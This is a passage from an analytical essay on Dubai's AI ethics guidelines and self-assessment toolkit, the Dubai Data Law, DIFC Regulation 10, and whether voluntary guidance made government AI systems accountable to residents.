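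Eighteen is a small number for a city whose government was working on 43 AI concepts and pilots in 2019, although some of those may not have been ready to assess. Smart Dubai also counted 17,178 visits to the guidelines' web pages, but visits do not show that anyone used the guidelines. The best evidence that the tool was useful is a report that it helped find ethical gaps RTA had overlooked. RTA's staff also said they learned about transparency and accountability from using it. But Smart Dubai did not give scores, describe the gaps or say whether RTA fixed them. It also did not name the 15 projects, so it is unclear whether they included RTA's expression-reading cameras.

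The electricity and water authority, DEWA, assessed 13 projects and published an average score of 89.95%, according to the Government of Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Electricity and Water Authority (DEWA) Adopts Smart Dubai’s Ethical AI Toolkit*, a press release from November 2020. DEWA looks more closely at any project that scores below the minimum it set for success, but the press release does not give that minimum. An average can hide a bad result, since twelve projects at 95% and one at 29% would produce almost the same figure. Many of the projects, such as forecasting solar power and controlling gas turbines, do not make decisions about individual people, so the guidelines on appeals would hardly matter for them. The guidelines might matter for a project that detects tampering, if it leads DEWA to accuse a customer.

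Other claims of compliance are vaguer. *Smart Dubai*, a case study from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), describes Rashid and the office's other AI projects as designed to follow the ethics guidelines. Rashid launched in 2016, more than two years before the guidelines, so this can only be true of later changes to it. The case study also includes no score for Rashid.

All accounts of the tool's use in Dubai come from the agencies or from Song, an employee of the office's successor. They are probably reliable on which bodies adopted the tool, but they are weaker evidence that it made any system fairer.

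Bin Bishr had a narrower measure of success, saying in the February 2020 press release that clear guidelines would "prevent a fragmented approach to ethics". The toolkit gave agencies a common set of questions, but much of the fragmentation remained because RTA made it mandatory while others could ignore it, DEWA chose its own pass mark, and each organisation scored its own answers.

### Answering to someone outside

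Self-assessment is different from being accountable to someone else. *System Cards for AI-Based Decision-Making for Public Policy* (2022) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions and make binding decisions. A department can learn a lot from assessing itself, but because the actor and the forum are the same organisation, nobody can make it answer questions it would rather avoid.

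This weakness is common outside Dubai too. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises research which found that nearly all AI ethics tools are for internal use only, generally with no requirement to publish the results. The researchers warned that without outside oversight, organisations could adopt a "checklist mentality" and make gestures that amount to ethics washing.

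Smart Dubai (2019), which announced the AI Ethics Advisory Board's first meeting that March, said the board's job was to explore practical uses of AI ethics and offer strategic advice. Bin Bishr wrote in The National that the board was "overseeing the future development" of the guidelines and toolkit, which means it oversaw the documents, not the AI systems. Nothing in its published remit let it inspect a system, hear a resident's complaint or order a department to stop, so it was not a forum in Bovens's sense.

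The board's membership would also have made it a weak judge. The chairman, Younus Al Nasser, was Bin Bishr's assistant director general, and two more of the 12 people named worked for Smart Dubai. DEWA, Dubai Police, IBM, Microsoft and Google had seats, so organisations that built or used AI were advising on the standards for it. Some members came from outside these bodies, including a policy researcher from a Dubai government school and a member of an OECD expert group, but no one on the published list represented residents or a civil society group.

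Smart Dubai claimed in its launch announcement that the public would trust AI more because people could see companies following advice "published transparently online". But the published advice doesn't show whether a company follows it. For that, people would need to see completed assessments, and none for an individual system is known to be public. They would also need a way to check the answers, since a company could assess itself too generously.

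It is also unclear whether residents could contest a decision in practice. The guidelines recommend an appeal procedure but do not give anyone a right to one. None of the agencies' accounts mentions a resident who challenged an AI decision or gives the number of decisions overturned. RTA's rule comes closest to an obligation, but it makes the tool mandatory, not an appeal procedure, and an organisation can complete the tool while admitting that it offers no appeal.

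Independent research supports some of these doubts. In *The Future of AI in the GCC Post-NPM Landscape*, Albous, Alboloushi and Lacheret (2025) compared AI policy in the UAE and Kuwait, using 62 public documents and 39 interviews with officials. Smart Dubai was one of their cases. They credit the UAE's concentrated authority and credible sanctions with turning pilots into hundreds of working services. But they conclude that efficiency gains serve wider social goals only if enforceable safeguards support them, and they warn that voluntary codes often turn into ethics washing when there is little incentive to enforce them.

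Their account also suggests that Dubai could have enforced its ethics guidelines more firmly. They describe how the city required departments to join a shared data system and had one office monitor compliance, whereas Song calls compliance with the AI principles "decentralized". The researchers interviewed only officials, so their study shows less about how residents experienced these policies.

Self-assessment is probably weakest as a check on surveillance. Bin Bishr listed police and security among the fields for Dubai's AI projects, and people flagged by a camera may never find out, which leaves them unable to appeal. The federal guidelines give the example of a border camera that mistakes a traveller's tic, caused by Tourette syndrome, for suspicious behaviour. They recommend updating the data after the first incident so that the traveller isn't stopped on every later trip. This doesn't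 prevent the first stop, and it works only if someone recognises the mistake. Travellers may be reluctant to complain in a country that human rights groups have criticised for prosecuting the government's critics. Albous and colleagues cite wider research that describes political abuse of AI as an often neglected problem, and a scoring tool that the police fill in themselves would be unlikely to expose such abuse.

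### The office's replies

Andrew Collinge, an adviser to Smart Dubai, responded in 2019 to the criticism that AI ethics principles are too broad to mean much by writing, "We do not necessarily disagree." He wondered whether the office would still be using the toolkit in three years, but defended it as a way to learn by doing and to signal that ethics matters. This is a reasonable defence of a first attempt, since RTA's experience suggests that a checklist can help a team that wants to find its own mistakes, and a tougher process might have discouraged agencies from trying it. But Collinge's claim is weaker than Bin Bishr's, because a signal from the government does not make any particular system accountable.

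After she left, the office accepted much of the case for outside checks. In 2021, Digital Dubai's *An update on our next steps towards safe and fair AI* proposed "going further than our existing toolkit" through assurance, which gives third parties trustworthy information about a system's fairness, safety or reliability. The office planned three trials and a training course for officials, and called audits "integral" to future public services. The article doesn't say who would carry out the audits or whether residents would see the results.

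In 2025 Dubai made it compulsory for its government bodies, and those working with them, to label content they made with the help of AI, according to Gulf News' *Sheikh Hamdan launches human-machine icons*. The labels show how people and machines shared the work on a publication, which is useful to readers but does not help an applicant whom an AI system has refused. *An analysis of Dubai’s new Human-Machine Collaboration Classification System*, by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, adds that it remains to be seen whether anyone will face sanctions for failing to disclose AI use or for disclosing it dishonestly.

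## Data sharing, regulation and trust in government

Bin Bishr's plans for AI depended on data that Dubai's departments kept separate. On a 2017 panel, she said that "Data is at the core of smart cities". Eye of Riyadh reported that her office was building tools to turn that data into policies that would improve happiness. The next year, she told GovInsider that even government bodies had to understand "the new way of handling data". By then, almost 300 civil servants had benefited from diploma courses on using and managing data.

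She explained the problem more fully in an interview for a 2018 business guide, Oxford Business Group's *Aisha bin Bishr, Director-General, Smart Dubai Office*. Before the city's data programme, she said, agencies had no idea how useful their own data was. Her office planned to open 400 data sets over two years, starting at 50 a quarter. Her examples were the yearly number of traffic accidents and the occupancy of hospital beds. She defined "open" as collecting and classifying the data, which falls short of publishing it, so the target does not show how much the public would be able to read.

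She also wanted to combine data from every government body into a virtual adviser for each resident, business and potential investor. It would suggest where to buy a house or which school to choose. This is a much bigger step than sharing statistics such as a count of occupied hospital beds, which reveals nothing about any patient. To be useful to a family, the adviser may need data on its income and its children's ages. In the interview she did not discuss what residents would have to give up. She said only that a planned law for private companies would let the city use their data "in a regulated and safe way".

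### What the Dubai Data Law requires

Dubai made data sharing a legal requirement. The ruler issued the Dubai Data Law on 16 October 2015, about six weeks before Bin Bishr's permanent office was established. Its text, the Government of Dubai's *Law No. (26) of 2015 Regulating Data Dissemination and Exchange* (2015), requires all of Dubai's government bodies to share their data, including the authorities that run its free zones. A supervising body decides which federal bodies, companies and individuals must do the same. The law could therefore already cover private data three years before Bin Bishr spoke of a separate law for it.

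A department has to sort its data according to a city manual, submit a plan with deadlines for releasing and exchanging the data, adapt its computer systems and report on progress. The supervising body can investigate complaints, and its inspectors can record violations. Under the law, the chairman of the Executive Council is to set the penalties in a later resolution.

The law divides all data about Dubai into two classes. Departments may release open data to anyone, with few or no restrictions. Shared data passes only between the bodies covered by the law, under conditions that the supervising body sets. The accident figures in Bin Bishr's example would probably be open, while a list of named licence holders that two departments both need would be shared.

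The law has no class for data that must not be shared, so confidentiality depends on the conditions for sharing. Departments must follow confidentiality rules and protect the privacy of "legally protected customer Data". The supervising body must also approve a policy for confidential data about individuals and companies. These clauses leave the definition of confidential data to other laws and later policies. The most promising safeguard allows Dubai's data to be used only for "its intended purposes", but the law does not specify who decides those purposes, and the same article makes the data a government asset.

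Nick O'Connell, a lawyer at Al Tamimi & Company, wrote that this was not a data protection law. O'Connell (2015) was writing before the text was available, and he understood the law to cover only data that does not identify anyone, such as the number of schoolchildren in his neighbourhood, as opposed to the ages of his own son and daughter. He was right about the law's purpose but probably wrong about its reach, because the text defines data as information of any kind and expects departments to hold confidential data about individuals. This makes his warning more important, since personal records can apparently move between departments under a law that does little to protect them. His colleague Saleem (2016), who had the text, pointed to the duty of confidentiality but found it hard to predict what state ownership of the data would mean in practice.

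The UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law No. (45) of 2021* (2021), the federal data protection law, does not fill the gap. Article 2 exempts government data, government entities that control or process personal data, and personal data held by the security and judicial authorities. Government-owned companies may still have to comply, because the law's definition of an establishment includes them. The digital rights group SMEX criticises the exemptions for allowing "function creep", in which an organisation finds new uses for data it already holds, much as RTA did with its cameras.

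Dubai has since gone further with sharing. In April 2026 the crown prince ordered departments to put all services for individuals and businesses on one platform within a year, according to Dubai Protocol's *Hamdan bin Mohammed directs Dubai government entities* (2026). He described a city that data and AI would manage "autonomously". Yet MENA Startup Digest's *Digital Dubai Unveils Updated Data Manual To Standardize Government AI Readiness* describes the latest manual as a way to move the government beyond "fragmented data practices". If departments still needed such a manual more than ten years after the law, Bin Bishr was right that they had to learn how to handle data as well as be told to share it.

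### The argument for guidance first

Bin Bishr took a different approach to AI. In the January 2019 launch statement from Smart Dubai, she and her office argued as follows:

- Governments, businesses and non-governmental organisations understand that AI needs regulation.
- The field is not mature enough for fixed rules.
- Organisations still need guidance, and regulators need to start learning how to oversee AI.
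- Restrictions could stifle innovation.
- The city should therefore offer advice, which it would keep revising as the technology changed.

The need for regulation is the least controversial of these claims, although she supported it only by saying that others agreed. Nidal Al Tunaiji gives a better reason in an opinion article for Al Bayan, *الإمارات تكتب قانون المستقبل* (2026) ("The Emirates writes the law of the future"). He asks who reviews an algorithm's decision about someone's future, and who takes responsibility if it is wrong. Dubai's guidelines recommended answers to both questions, but adopting them was voluntary.

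Her claim that the field was too young is persuasive for technical rules. If Dubai had prescribed a method for explaining AI decisions in 2019, it would probably suit few of today's systems. But a duty to tell applicants that software refused them, and to let them appeal to a person, hardly depends on how the software works. She also did not say how anyone would know when the field was mature enough, and if rapid change is a reason to wait, the wait could be indefinite. Al Tunaiji was still warning against rigid rules for a fast-changing technology in October 2026, though as an argument for flexible laws and not for waiting. That same month Dubai announced a programme to assess hundreds of cases for AI agents across 33 government entities, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026).

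The Dubai Data Law, which Bin Bishr's office knew well, offered a solution to this problem. The law requires data sharing and leaves the details to a manual, which officials can update without a new law. Dubai could likewise have required a way to appeal AI decisions and left the technical methods to a manual. Bin Bishr left out this option in her choice between fixed rules and voluntary advice.

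Her claim that organisations needed guidance is better supported, since RTA's staff found ethical gaps with the toolkit's help. It is less clear that regulators learned much. Her adviser Andrew Collinge hoped self-assessments would create a "feedback loop" for improving the city's guidance, but the office did not check the answers and reported only 18 assessed projects after about a year.

Bin Bishr gave no example of an AI project that a rule would have prevented, so her concern about innovation is plausible but untested. The launch statement also includes an opposing argument, that organisations might hold back on research because they were unsure what the government would do next. Voluntary guidance reduces this uncertainty only a little, because a company that follows it must still guess what a later law will require. The UAE also already had a way to combine rules with experiments. According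 to Latham & Watkins' *AI in the UAE* (2025), a 2018 federal law lets the cabinet grant innovative projects interim licences and temporary exemptions while officials draft suitable legislation.

Collinge was less confident than Bin Bishr that rules would follow. Writing about two months after the launch, he saw "no clear path to hard(er) regulation", because Dubai, like almost everywhere else, was at an early stage with AI. He also partly accepted the criticism that ethical principles are too broad to mean much. The critics wanted governments to train public staff in good judgement instead. Collinge thought the office might find other policy tools that worked better.

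His admission is a problem for her argument. Guidance can prepare officials to write rules only if they learn something from using it that is precise enough to put in a rule. If the principles are too broad, a department can follow them for years without learning, for example, how quickly it should answer an appeal. Collinge's best reply is that a city is closer to the development and use of AI than a national or international body, so it can notice sooner what works. This is a good reason to experiment in Dubai, if someone collects the results.

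### Which rules came later

Dubai announced an AI Policy for Government Entities in April 2025, more than six years after the toolkit. Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed reviews first edition of Dubai State of AI Report* (2025) calls it a "unified governance framework" for all government departments, with principles of explainability, human-centricity, interoperability and proactive regulation. This wording suggests that the government expects every department to comply, but the announcement mentions no penalty, inspector or right of appeal. The policy is probably binding as an internal instruction, but confirming this would require its text, which has not been found.

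The only sign of how Dubai carries out the policy is a course, described by Dubai Media Office, that trains departments' chief AI officers to implement it. Digital Dubai also released further guidance, a white paper to help departments adopt AI in a coordinated way, according to Dubai Media Office's *Digital Dubai launches AI Integration Matrix Framework to accelerate AI adoption*.

The government also has some influence through its spending. In October 2025 Dubai's finance department called on government bodies to give AI contracts to companies with a Dubai AI Seal. The department's head spoke of "requiring" the seal, according to Dubai Media Office, but The National's *Dubai Finance Department urges government agencies to use companies with AI seals* (2025) describes the call as a reminder. Either way, suppliers could have a strong incentive to get the seal. But it certifies the company,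 and a trusted company can still sell a department a system that treats some applicants unfairly.

The clearest binding rules apply in the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a free zone with its own data protection law. The centre enacted Regulation 10 on 1 September 2023. *DIFC Data Protection Regulations, Regulation 10* (2023), included in AGORA, a database of AI laws, requires firms to tell users when an AI system processes personal data in ways that people do not initiate or control. Firms must also explain the system's purposes and limits. If its processing may have a discriminatory effect, the system must request human intervention, and anyone affected can ask for evidence that it does so. People can also file a complaint challenging the outcome. Several of these safeguards resemble non-binding recommendations in the ethics guidelines.

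The regulation also gives Dubai's voluntary guidance a small legal role. Firms must tell users which codes or principles they followed in designing a system. These may include the Dubai Digital Authority's, presumably the AI ethics guidelines, but a firm can choose a different code, such as the OECD's. In 2019 nobody checked firms' claims about the principles they followed. Under the regulation, a false claim may lead to investigation and enforcement, according to Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026).

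Regulation 10 is weak evidence for Bin Bishr's view that guidance should come before rules. It came after the toolkit, but a different body wrote it as part of data protection law, and Mayer Brown traces its concepts to the OECD, Britain and the European Union. For high-risk processing, the centre issued the rule before the guidance. The regulation bans commercial use of AI systems for certain high-risk purposes unless they meet four conditions, one of which is that the data protection commissioner has set certification requirements. In January 2026 Mayer Brown still expected guidance on those requirements later that year, so firms had waited more than two years for guidance they needed to comply. This supports her concern about regulators imposing restrictions before they know what to ask for. Noqta (2026), a less authoritative source, gives the compliance deadline as 1 January 2026.

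The centre is already revising the regulation. It opened a 30-day consultation on 18 June 2026, according to *DIFC gives firms 30 days to respond to new AI data rules* (Dayanand, 2026). The proposals would add safety to the design requirements and let the commissioner recognise outside certification schemes. Firms that do not need a special officer for autonomous systems would still have to make someone responsible for compliance (Hadef & Partners, 2026). There are no reports yet that the centre has adopted the changes. But binding rules can evidently be revised, so the fact that the technology keeps changing is a weaker reason to rely on voluntary guidance.

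Other binding rules cover particular uses of AI. Latham & Watkins cite a 2023 Dubai law that bans self-driving vehicles from the roads without an RTA licence, and a health authority policy that requires independent validation of medical AI. They describe the 2024 federal AI charter and the federal ethics guide as non-binding. No general AI law is forthcoming "at present", according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates*. The ruler of Dubai, as the UAE's prime minister, approved a federal AI and data authority on 14 June 2026, according to TradeArabia's *UAE to set up new data, artificial intelligence authority* (2026). The new authority may eventually lead to a general AI law.

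Dubai's record therefore fits Bin Bishr's sequence only in part. Rules followed guidance in finance, transport and health, but there is no evidence that regulators based them on lessons from the toolkit. The rules also covered companies sooner than government. A customer of a bank in the financial centre can challenge an AI system's decision under a published regulation, but someone refused a licence by a Dubai department has no equivalent AI rule to cite.

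### Residents' trust and investors' trust

In 2019 Bin Bishr's office was concerned with residents' trust in AI systems. Collinge cited Sidewalk Toronto, a plan for a high-tech district in Canada that ran into public concern about data privacy. Residents in that position want to know what a system does with their data, whether it treats them fairly and who will correct a mistake. The federal data law exempts government bodies, which makes these questions harder to answer.

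In Moscow in 2025 she talked mainly about investors. She told Arab News that the most critical mechanism was "trust through governments", which create "transparent, predictable frameworks that share risks fairly". She thought such frameworks would give companies the confidence to invest in projects for the public good, and that the main obstacle was a lack of collaboration, not of technology or money. In the earlier Oxford Business Group interview, she had named attracting investors as one goal of the smart city project and said that laws should be "conducive" to their investments.

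Her praise for regulatory stability seems to conflict with her earlier reluctance to set fixed rules, since guidance that officials keep revising is not very predictable. The two views are compatible if a government keeps the basic duties stable and announces changes to the details in advance. The financial centre's public consultation is one way to do this. She did not explain in the published interview how she would reconcile the two views.

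Investors and residents can also want different things. A company may trust a government that promises not to tighten its AI rules for ten years, but a resident harmed by the company's system in the second year would want the rules to change. Some measures help both. With a clear appeal procedure, for example, companies know what they must provide and residents know what to expect. But investors can keep their money out of Dubai until they get terms they trust, while residents have to use the licensing office whether or not they trust its software. Heavy use of an AI service is therefore poor evidence that people trust it.
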